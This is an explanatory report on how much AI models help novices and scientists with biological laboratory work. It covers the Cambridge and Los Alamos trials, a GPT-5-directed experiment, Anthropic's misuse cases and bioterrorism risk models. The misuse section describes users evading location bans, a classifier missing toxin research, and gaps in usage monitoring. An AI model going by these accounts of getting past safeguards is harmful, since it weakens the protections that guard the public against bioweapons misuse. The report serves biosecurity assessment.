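Even a connected plan records only what somebody intends to do. The author can write that a step works, but in a laboratory it might fail for reasons nobody wrote down. Anthropic warned that a procedure with a perfect score would still leave a significant gap between writing it and carrying it out, because the work is difficult even for experts. The staff at Stepnogorsk ran into this kind of gap.

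A critical mistake in a written plan doesn't always mean the project would fail. Someone who carried out the flawed procedure might notice the problem, ask the model about it and try again, which participants in a writing task can't do. Planning trials could therefore underestimate the danger from people who can recover from their mistakes, and could overestimate it from people who can't do the laboratory work.

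## Laboratory trials with and without AI

Researchers can only find out whether people can do what a plan describes by having them try it in a laboratory. Very few such trials are public. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

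### A trial with 153 novices

Nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques it required. Most participants were undergraduates, and about half had a background in biological subjects. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could choose from the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off.

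The researchers blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices and network, including the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. They also blocked email and messaging so that participants couldn't ask a friend who knew biology. Four people in the internet group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who assessed their samples didn't. Two couriers collected the samples, labelled only with codes, and shuffled those from different groups together before testing. The researchers had publicly registered their main outcome before the work began, so they couldn't pick the most striking result afterwards. They later adjusted a few standards. For instance, they lowered the standard for one task to match what their own staff could achieve, but they did so before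 learning who had been in which group.

The tasks used low-risk materials to represent the laboratory work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants warmed up by measuring tiny volumes of liquid, then faced three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. A further task was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. The researchers told participants what result they needed, but participants had to find their own methods and pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as many times as they liked.

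### Nine people finished

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or raised it to about 2.6 times what it was without AI.

There were so few successes that one more in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead. The researchers had expected many more people to finish, 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group, and recruited enough participants to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large.

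Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. An effect of that size would nearly double novices' chances of finishing, from 6.6% to about 12%.

The trial is strong evidence against an effect as large as its designers expected. If 40% of novices with AI could finish, about 31 of the 77 would be expected to do so, but only four did. According to Active Site, many experts were surprised. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* examines their predictions.

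More people completed the individual tasks than the whole set, and the AI group did better on all but one:

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
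| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four.

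Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger, 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. This suggests a real effect but isn't conclusive. The researchers compared several tasks without the kind of correction for multiple comparisons that OpenAI had used in its 2024 study, and with one, this result would not have been significant. Excluding people who dropped out also weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives, although equal numbers stayed in each group.

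More than half of the novices in the internet group, who had no AI, taught themselves to grow cells. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. For this skill, at least, the result fits Jia and colleagues' view that inexperience is a weak barrier.

### Combining the tasks

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model uses each task's results to improve the estimates for the others, while allowing for differences between tasks and between people. It estimates that a novice with AI would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a novice without it (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% probability that AI helps at all.

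For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, even though four people finished with AI and five without it. Under the model, much of that difference is luck, and the tasks where the AI group did better raise the estimate. Combining the tasks this way is reasonable if AI helps with most laboratory tasks in similar ways, but less reasonable if it gives good advice about growing cells and bad advice about DNA. There is some evidence that this happened.

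The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered beforehand. Its most useful result may be the upper end of the interval, which implies that mid-2025 models probably did not triple the typical novice's chances of success at a task like these.

The researchers then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, from starting a task to completing it. A larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached 21 of the steps, all but the last step of the DNA task. (Active Site's shorter summary counts 16 of 17.) This count makes the AI group's advantage look more certain than it is, because the steps aren't independent. Everyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so a group that gets ahead early will tend to stay ahead. Some of the early steps also required very little, such as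 reporting that one had started.

A separate model that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The trial ended after eight weeks, so it doesn't show whether this matters for risk. With more time, the people who had got further might have finished, or they might all have stopped at the same difficult step.

### How participants used the models

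The AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day to the models, and 60% of its members uploaded images for analysis. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can demonstrate techniques.

Over the weeks, people with AI also became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the researchers attribute the AI group's disappointment to the models rather than to the difficulty of the work.

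People who used AI more heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells. This is hard to interpret because people who are stuck ask more questions. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Everybody had four hours of training in using AI before the trial, but that may not have been enough. If so, the trial underestimates what the same models could do for a novice who used them well.

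The models were least reliable on the DNA task, where they often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner than people without it, but were no quicker to request the right materials.

### Where the DNA task went wrong

In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right components and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then assemble the DNA in the laboratory. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of how the AI group did at each stage.

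The original records seemed to point to a lack of hands-on skill. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and 56 of these requests were recorded as correct. Only 12 people went on to succeed, so 44 appeared to have planned the work properly and then failed in the laboratory.

But many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 participants, 27 had used the wrong components. Four more had the right components but used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded.

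| Stage | Original records | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Right components | 56 | 33 |
| Right method as well | not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success at the hands-on step | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

In both the original records and the reanalysis, 48 people requested materials and then failed. The original records placed 44 of these failures at the hands-on step. In the reanalysis, 31 of the 48 had already made planning errors, and the other 17 failed with a workable plan. The original coding counted a request as correct if it included the right components, which made a planning problem look like a lack of manual skill.

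The difference matters for predicting what a better model would do. If a model had led all 60 people to the right components and method, the original figures imply that it would have corrected four people's choices and that, at a 21% success rate, about one of those four would have succeeded. The new figures imply 31 corrected choices and, at a 41% success rate, about 13 more successes, which would have more than doubled the total. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions much better.

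Thirteen is probably too many, because the 41% comes only from the people who chose correctly. They may have been more careful than the others, or better at getting help, and so may also have been better in the laboratory. Nobody can tell how the other 31 would have done with a workable plan. If all of them had still failed, the hands-on success rate would be 12 out of 60, or 20%, which is close to the original figure. But 41% might also be too low, because some of the 29 may have found the right combination late and run out of time.

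These counts cover only the AI group, so they don't show how much the models' mistakes reduced uplift. In the internet group, 14 of 76 people succeeded at the same task, but an assessor would also need to know how often that group chose the wrong components. If it did so less often than the AI group, bad advice from the models may have cancelled out some of their help, whereas equal rates would mean the models didn't help with that step.

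### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller study tried a different way of handling people who get stuck. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology had three days to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet.

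Three of the five people with AI completed all three days on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with AI and three without. A chemical test then confirmed the intended protein in samples from three people with AI and two without.

These numbers are far too small to show an effect. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still finish at least that far ahead on the first attempt about a quarter of the time by chance. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, including by advising them before a second attempt. This help may partly explain why the gap narrowed, and it means the final totals don't show what novices could do alone.

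The researchers learned more from watching participants. Early sessions used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. It often told participants to press a red button on equipment that had none. Participants also found the voice and video distracting and generally went back to text. The false instructions seemed to disappear with o1, but participants complained that its answers were too long and slowed them down.

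Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal significance tests make little sense for uplift studies, because people's abilities and motivation vary so much. They prefer to record the number and type of mistakes at each stage. They also recommend dividing a task into independent segments, so that people who fail one can still attempt the next.

The DNA task in the Cambridge trial shows how useful segments could be. If the researchers had eventually given a workable plan to everyone who chose the wrong components or method, they would have learned how many of those 31 people could do the hands-on part. The 41% would then have been a measurement for the whole group instead of an upper figure for those who planned well.

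Significance tests are still needed, however. Observers can see that a model confused somebody about a button, but they need a reasonably large comparison group to tell whether AI helped more people than it hindered. A large trial can provide both kinds of evidence if the researchers keep good records. SecureBio and RAND could correct the DNA results only because participants had kept notebooks.

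The Los Alamos researchers also advise choosing tasks that few or no people can complete without AI. If most of the comparison group succeeds, there is little room for AI to improve the success rate. But if the whole task is too hard, almost nobody finishes it with AI either, as the Cambridge trial shows. Designers have to guess the right difficulty before they know how much the AI will help, and a wrong guess does less damage when each segment of the task is measured separately.

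### Keeping up with new models

Laboratory trials take much longer than the time between new model releases. Four new frontier models came out during the Cambridge trial, according to an essay that one of its leaders wrote for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Participants received GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, so the results are mostly about older models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers published the results in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session.

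The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of a good question benchmark. The METR essay puts that cost at about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Finding people to run a trial is harder than finding the money. This one took the full attention of four people for more than a year, though the next should be quicker now that they know how to run one.

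The essay proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first, rather than a trial for every new model. The trials would check whether the quicker tests companies run before each release still predict what people can do in a laboratory. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest using a few large trials to find out exactly where AI helps people, then building benchmarks around those points and running them on every new model.

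Testing after release makes sense only if a company can respond to a bad result. A company can strengthen the safeguards on a model that people use through a website, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The METR essay acknowledges this limit and advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good safeguards also take months to build.

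No public trial seems to have measured yet how much 2026 models help people in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, relies on the mid-2025 results for its evidence about physical work. In November 2026, Reflection, which makes Beam, said its own laboratory trials for more capable models were at an early stage. Novices in the *Beam Model Technical Report* trial only had to write plans. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using a competing model, Kimi K3.

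The UK government has some laboratory evidence of its own, but little of it is public. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* covers the trends report that UK AISI published in December 2025. The institute's internal studies found that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have AI. This finding doesn't measure uplift without a comparison group's success rate, since some novices in the Cambridge trial also succeeded at hard tasks without AI.

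The institute did compare written work with and without AI. According to Transformer, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. Together with the Cambridge results, this suggests that AI improves people's written procedures much more than their success in carrying them out. But the two studies differed in their tasks and participants, which may explain some of the contrast.

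Tests of models alone are also getting closer to everyday laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data, because real results are messier than the figures in scientific papers. A model that does well on the benchmark might help a novice whose experiment has failed. But, like a written troubleshooting question, the benchmark gives the model information that a novice would have to produce and select.

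Trials with experienced participants would be harder to run. The METR essay points out that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices. Success is also harder to define for original research than for an established procedure, and research with possible harmful uses needs closer oversight. Active Site suggests PhD students as one group for future trials. They would be easier to recruit than senior specialists and could attempt the same tasks as the novices, so researchers could measure how much prior training changes the benefit of AI.

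### Beyond the trial laboratory

Participants in the Cambridge trial worked in a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, so they didn't have to obtain materials, set up equipment or hide what they were doing. Safety officers supervised them, and the researchers returned some test results within a day. A person working in secret would have none of these advantages, so even the internet group's 6.6% could be too high for somebody starting from nothing.

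The tasks were also separate. For safety, the researchers designed them so that participants could not combine the products into a working project, and they supplied much of the starting material. The nine people who finished therefore passed three tests without having to make the results fit together. The trial did not cover integration, which is Ouagrham-Gormley's main concern, or scale-up, stabilisation and the other later stages of making a weapon. At Los Alamos, each day's work depended on the day before, but the whole task involved only one person working for three days.

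Participants in both studies worked alone. In the Cambridge trial, a team of three people picked at random from the AI group would have about a 15% chance of including somebody who had completed all three core tasks. A team's chances might be higher because it could divide the tasks according to its members' strengths. But a real team would also have to coordinate its work and keep its plans secret, which past weapons programmes often did badly.

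The low success rates may also understate what people could do with more time. Half the internet group had succeeded at growing cells after about 45 days, compared with about 31 days for the AI group. Participants couldn't attempt the virus task until they had succeeded with the cells, and the RNA task only became available in the 23rd of the 39 sessions. The researchers also barred participants from studying the techniques at home. Someone with a year could keep trying, and a tool that helped them learn from each failure might make more difference than it did in eight weeks.

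A novice might also avoid most of the hands-on work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's lack of manual skill would then matter much less, and AI's help with planning would matter more. But the novice would depend on other people or companies, who might ask what the work was for. The commentary calls for a controlled study that follows such a project from design to physical result.

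## Observation of AI use in real biological work

Ouagrham-Gormley proposes watching scientists who use AI in their own experiments, whereas the laboratory trials gave people a task, a deadline and a stocked laboratory. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she warns that analysts who start from worst-case scenarios may overlook the trouble real users have in carrying out AI's instructions.

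Nobody seems to have published a study like this yet. The National Academies, one of the bodies she suggested for this work, published a report in 2025, but it was a technical assessment of biological tools, not a study of the people who use them. The closest evidence comes from surveys and interviews, a laboratory demonstration by OpenAI, and Anthropic's records of how some scientists used Claude.

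### What observation could add

An observer could follow a real project for a year, while the Cambridge trial ended after eight weeks with many participants still stuck. Real projects also involve teams, so if AI helped one scientist produce a better design, an observer could see whether the colleague who received it could use it. No public trial has tested how AI-assisted work passes between team members.

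Observation could also show how people recover from mistakes, which planning trials can't. Someone might notice a mistake the same afternoon, or three months later, after it has ruined a set of samples. An observer could record who noticed the mistake, how long that took, and whether AI helped or hindered.

The main drawback of observation is the lack of a comparison group. A laboratory that uses AI may finish early because its staff are skilled, rather than because of the AI. Researchers could address this by giving laboratories a new AI system in random order and using those still waiting as the comparison. But they would mostly be comparing new AI with old AI, because few biologists now work without AI. In Microbiology Society's *What do microbiologists think about artificial intelligence (AI)?* (2026), 79% of the 63 people who answered a survey in March said they used AI in their research.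 BioInformatics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) is Everywhere in Life Science Labs in 2026* reports 87% among 408 life scientists in April 2025, up from 75% in 2023.

### What scientists say about their own use

These surveys show that AI use is common, but not how much it helps with laboratory work. Pistoia Alliance's *London 2026 Conference Press Release* (2026) reports a poll at a life sciences conference with 300 attendees, in which only 1% saw value from AI in the wet lab, while 54% said that teams working on regulatory submissions benefited most. However, the poll seems to have asked people to pick the area with the greatest benefit, so someone who thought AI helped a fair amount in the laboratory, but more with regulatory submissions, wouldn't have chosen the laboratory.

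Anthropic (2025) had an AI system interview 125 scientists from more than 50 disciplines for 10 to 15 minutes each. The scientists mostly used AI for reviewing literature, coding and writing. In 79% of the interviews, a lack of trust in AI's reliability was the main barrier to using it more. One microbiologist had worked with bacteria that needed attention when they reached particular colours. People had to see these colours for themselves and seldom wrote them down.

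People may not describe their own AI use accurately, though. In the same project, 65% of 1,000 workers in a wide range of occupations described AI mainly as a collaborator, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. Anthropic's records of Claude conversations showed a nearly even split, 47% to 49%. Differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap. People may also rework an answer after the conversation ends, which the records can't show.

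For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do physical research, in their own workplaces where possible. The participants included a cell biologist and nuclear fusion scientists. Eight used AI for programming. Only four described using it during physical work, mainly to build or repair equipment, and none of those four worked in a wet lab.

The participants gave three main reasons for not using AI more in physical work. Mistakes could have serious consequences, and a neuroscientist who had spent months training a rat did not want to lose it to bad advice during surgery. Some laboratories ban phones and laptops, or require gloves that make these devices awkward to use, so the cell biologist carried a laminated copy of her instructions instead. Finally, participants doubted that AI could match the tacit knowledge of an experienced colleague.

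Gloves and device bans make it hard to use a model at the bench, however good its advice is. A hands-free assistant might remove some of these obstacles without any improvement in the model, so low use at the bench today is weak evidence that AI has little to offer there.

Even Hou and colleagues did not see the work as it happened. Much of it was too delicate to interrupt, so participants walked them through a simulated version. Most participants were early in their careers, and they were probably more open to AI than the average scientist.

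### An AI model directs an experiment

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a different arrangement, in which a model chose what to try and scientists did the manual work. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, asked GPT-5 to improve a routine and harmless procedure for copying DNA. In each of five rounds, the model proposed 8 to 10 variations. Scientists carried them out and gave the model the best results, which it used to propose the next set. They gave it no guidance apart from clarifying questions.

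The final procedure produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of starting DNA. Most of the improvement came from a second part of the procedure, for which GPT-5 had proposed 13 changes in a single round. The best of those changes was simple and gave a 36-fold improvement by itself, while the best result from the five rounds was a 2.6-fold improvement.

The scientists first tested each of the 44 variations from the five rounds only once. When they retested the best eight, many did less well. This tends to happen when people pick the highest of many noisy measurements. Even if all 44 variations had been equally good, the luckiest would typically have scored about 2.2 standard deviations above the average (a standard deviation measures how widely results are scattered). A team that lacked the resources to repeat its experiments might have based further work on a lucky result.

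The partners also compared people with a robot that could follow written instructions. Both carried out the standard procedure and one of GPT-5's early improvements. The improvement was 2.13-fold for the robot and 2.39-fold for the people, so the robot was nearly as good at showing which procedure worked better. But it produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the people did.

Automated laboratories have since run AI-designed experiments on a much larger scale. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes GPT-5 designing and running 36,000 experiments with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. But NTI judges that laboratory automation hasn't yet brought the transformation some people expected.

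OpenAI's study shows that a model can learn from real laboratory results, which no written test can establish. The study doesn't measure uplift, because it had no comparison team of scientists who spent five rounds on the same problem without GPT-5. The problem also suited the model unusually well, since each experiment took only a day or two and gave a clear number to improve. Someone troubleshooting a stalled long project may have neither quick experiments nor a clear number to work with.

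### Five cases from Anthropic

The scientists in these studies had agreed to take part, whereas those in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) had tried to avoid attention. The report describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development, three involving viruses and two involving toxins or venoms. The users had evaded Anthropic's ban on access from certain countries. The company withheld their names, institutions and locations.

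The first investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier (software that screens conversations for dangerous content) blocked a request for help with a grant application. Investigators traced the request to a service used by dozens of life scientists, some of whom had links to military institutions. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page also lists its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information as sources of leads.

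The amount of help varied between cases. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models over several weeks. Anthropic judged that the models gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design. In another case, a user had the more capable Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour.

The classifier blocked little of the activity in the two cases about toxins and venoms. Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, but these users were trained scientists working on new compounds with possible medical uses. The company banned their accounts for breaking its rules on location.

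Most of this help was with planning, analysis and writing, including grant applications and progress reports. Trials rarely test that kind of work, although research programmes need funding and organisation to run. The cases contain much less information about what happened in the laboratory.

Another part of the same report shows that usage records can sometimes cover more of a project. A group in Yemen used Claude to write software for a guided rocket. A test firing apparently failed, and within hours the group returned to Claude to find out why. A real failure followed by an attempt to recover is close to what Ouagrham-Gormley wants to observe. But the weapon was conventional, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only part of the programme.

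### What the cases show about intent

Anthropic writes of the scientists in the biological cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It presents the cases as evidence that state institutions doing sensitive research want access to its models, not as evidence of an imminent attack. Some details worried the company, such as a military institute's involvement and a user's request to keep descriptions in progress reports vague.

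Anthropic points out that the Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. An AI user could therefore describe a project honestly and still be wrong about its ultimate purpose.

Outside experts disagreed about how much to infer from the report. Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, saw "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who also reviewed it, thought it supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI. But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether anybody meant to turn the research into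 a weapon.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious. He told Gounder (2026) in an interview for *Anthropic report* that the cases were not enough to determine whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The pathogens were existing public health threats, and armed forces have ordinary reasons to study diseases that could affect their troops. Scientists might also hide their location simply to get access to the best tools for their careers. To judge a case, Koblentz would look at the researcher's publications, the institution, the funding and other evidence that the country had an active weapons programme.

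Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better than Weber's. Outsiders can't do the checks he describes because Anthropic withheld the necessary details. Withholding them was fair to people who may have done nothing wrong, but it means readers must rely on the company's judgement of how suspicious each case was.

### What usage records leave out

The five cases can't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples and doesn't say how many people used Claude for biology in total. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. As Gounder notes, the company doesn't say how many of the rest raised concerns.

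Even a very accurate monitor would mostly flag innocent people, because so many people use AI for science. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) estimates that ChatGPT users were sending nearly 8.4 million messages a week about advanced science and mathematics by the end of 2025. Suppose that one in a million of these came from somebody planning harm, and that a monitor caught 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others. Each week, it would flag about 8 harmful messages and 8,400 harmless ones. Investigators would have to tell them apart, often without knowing what the senders did in the laboratory.

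Monitoring also mainly detects what its designers thought to look for. All five of Anthropic's cases involved people who had evaded its location rules. Someone in a permitted country who asked ordinary-looking questions might never be noticed. The company keeps no record of some customers' conversations, and scientists can spread their work across several AI systems. In a survey by the software company Sapio Sciences, described in R&D World, 45% of scientists used public AI tools through personal accounts, so some of their use would be missing from an employer's records too.

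Usage records have no comparison group either. Drafting a grant application with Claude took an hour, but a trained virologist could write one without it, so the record doesn't show how much time Claude saved or whether the project depended on it. Anthropic estimated that Claude gave one researcher only limited help, but it based that estimate on its knowledge of what its models can do, not on a comparison with what the researcher would have achieved without Claude.

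The company also decides which cases to publish, and no law required it to publish these. It has reasons to show that its safeguards work, and it uses the report to argue for policies such as limiting access to advanced biological capabilities to trusted users. These motives don't make the account false. Volz's headline describes Anthropic as having "blocked" possible weapons efforts, but Claude had already helped with much of the work before the bans, and one operator regained access within days.

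### From open laboratories to covert ones

Findings about legitimate scientists apply better to some covert actors than to others. In a state programme like the Soviet one, most of the staff might be ordinary scientists who believe their work is peaceful. They would have colleagues, equipment and years to work, and might use AI much as other scientists do. By observing legitimate laboratories, evaluators could learn a good deal about how much AI would help these scientists with their individual tasks, but less about how secrecy would affect the programme as a whole.

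A study of legitimate scientists could overstate how much AI would help somebody working alone, because colleagues can catch an AI system's mistakes. It could also understate the help, because scientists who can ask each other have less need of AI. One of the fusion scientists Hou and colleagues interviewed said that people were much more comfortable trusting another person with important data. Somebody without a trustworthy person to ask might get more out of the same model, or might follow more of its bad advice.

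When GPT-5 proposed an experiment that needed materials the laboratory didn't have, OpenAI's partners moved it to a later round. A covert group might not be able to get the materials at all. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that export controls can force secret programmes to buy equipment from several sources, and the pieces may not work together. The programmes then need more experiments to make the pieces compatible, which takes time and exposes gaps in their knowledge. The threat of an inspection or a police visit can also interrupt the work, and the biological agents may not survive a move.

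Researchers could learn more about the conditions a covert group might face by observing new and poorly equipped laboratories as well as established ones. A small team setting up its first laboratory has to find suppliers, make unfamiliar equipment work and solve problems with few experienced colleagues nearby. If AI sped up this work, that finding would be more relevant to a covert group than evidence that AI sped up an experiment in a well-run university laboratory. But the team could still ask a supplier or another scientist for help, so observers would need to record each time it did.

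## From test results to estimates of risk

Even if a laboratory trial found a large uplift, that result alone would not establish how likely an attack is. Risk also depends on how many people could attempt one, how many of them want to, what else might stop them, and how much harm they would do if they succeeded. For example, if AI tripled the success rate of a group in which nobody wanted a weapon, the risk from that group would still be zero.

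*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* expresses risk as N × P × H, where N is the number of attempts each year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from a successful one. Suppose somebody makes an attempt once every ten years, with a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people. The formula gives 100 expected deaths a year (0.1 × 0.01 × 100,000). This is an average over many imaginary years, nearly all of which have no deaths. Uplift trials measure part of P, but AI could also raise N if people who would have dismissed the idea came to think they could succeed.

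The paper uses the formula to estimate the cost of AI-assisted cyberattacks in dollars, starting from estimates of existing damage from cybercrime. It gives no figure for biology because the public evidence is too limited. Most tests of AI cover the stages where people mainly need information, and there are no agreed tests for the later stages, where the potential consequences are greatest.

### Scores are not probabilities

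In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, Walsh (2024) tried to convert the results of OpenAI's 2024 study of people planning with GPT-4 into a rough estimate of expected deaths. Walsh treated the accuracy scores for each stage as chances of success, so that 4 out of 10 became 40%, and multiplied them across the five stages. With an assumed toll of 100,000 deaths, this gave 500 expected deaths without GPT-4 and 1,700 with it.

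If every stage had the same score, those totals would mean about 3.5 and 4.4 out of 10 at each stage. A gain of less than one point per stage more than tripled the result because it compounded over five stages. Any error in turning scores into probabilities would compound in the same way.

Walsh presented the scenario as theoretical, since a plan's score isn't the chance that somebody could carry it out. A plan that earns 4 marks out of 10 may have no chance of working.

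### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Peppin and colleagues quoted a list of stages from Sandberg and Nelson, who had already built a mathematical model around it. In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Sandberg and Nelson asked whether the greater danger came from the many people with few resources or the few people with a lot. In their model, an actor has to pass a series of independent steps, and the chance of passing each one depends on the actor's "power". Most actors have little power and a few have a great deal. This chance follows an S-shaped curve, so it stays low for weak actors, then climbs steeply and levels off as power increases.

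A simplified example shows how the number of steps affects whether weak or strong actors account for most of the expected successes. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 20% chance of passing any given step, and ten strong actors each have a 90% chance. If there are ten steps and everybody tries, the expected number of successes is about 0.001 among the weak actors and 3.5 among the strong ones. With only three steps, the expected number is 80 among the weak actors and about 7 among the strong ones.

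Sandberg and Nelson concluded that if an attack or accident happened, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. If AI let people skip steps, it could therefore change who is most dangerous. They also found that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits who succeeds the most.

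In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that by far the hardest step in causing a global catastrophe with a new organism is learning how it spreads in the outside world. The organism's makers can't work this out from its design or reproduce the spread well in a laboratory. Montague concludes that only well-resourced actors who intend harm could manage this step, and that AI would not remove the difficulty.

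Montague argues on theoretical grounds that this step is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, but nobody has measured the difference. The argument also applies only to new organisms. Someone who wanted to recreate a known virus could avoid much of the problem, and researchers' most detailed public estimate covers that case.

### Six numbers for a lone attacker

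*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. A "lone" attacker can be up to five people, as long as they are not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. An epidemic means more than 10,000 deaths within three years from a disease that spreads between people. Righetti chose such attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves AI more room to improve their chances. The estimate leaves out states, larger groups and other kinds of weapon, so Righetti regards it as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

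The model multiplies six numbers, most of them estimated separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. The table gives Righetti's estimates for today and for a scenario in which AI helps with laboratory work and planning. Where a cell has three figures, they are for PhDs, STEM graduates and others, in that order.

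| Parameter | Baseline | With AI help | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Same | Statistics on degrees and wealth |
| Share who could do the laboratory work | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% | Expert opinion and surveys |
| Share of those who could overcome practical obstacles | 67%; 26–33%; 26–33% | Same | Past plots and other comparisons |
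| Number per million capable people who would try in a year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 | Case studies and rates of other violence |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% | Same | Private conversations with experts |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Same | Natural pandemics |
| **Yearly chance of an epidemic** | **0.15% (0.02–1.4%)** | **1.0% (0.15–13%)** | **Simulation** |

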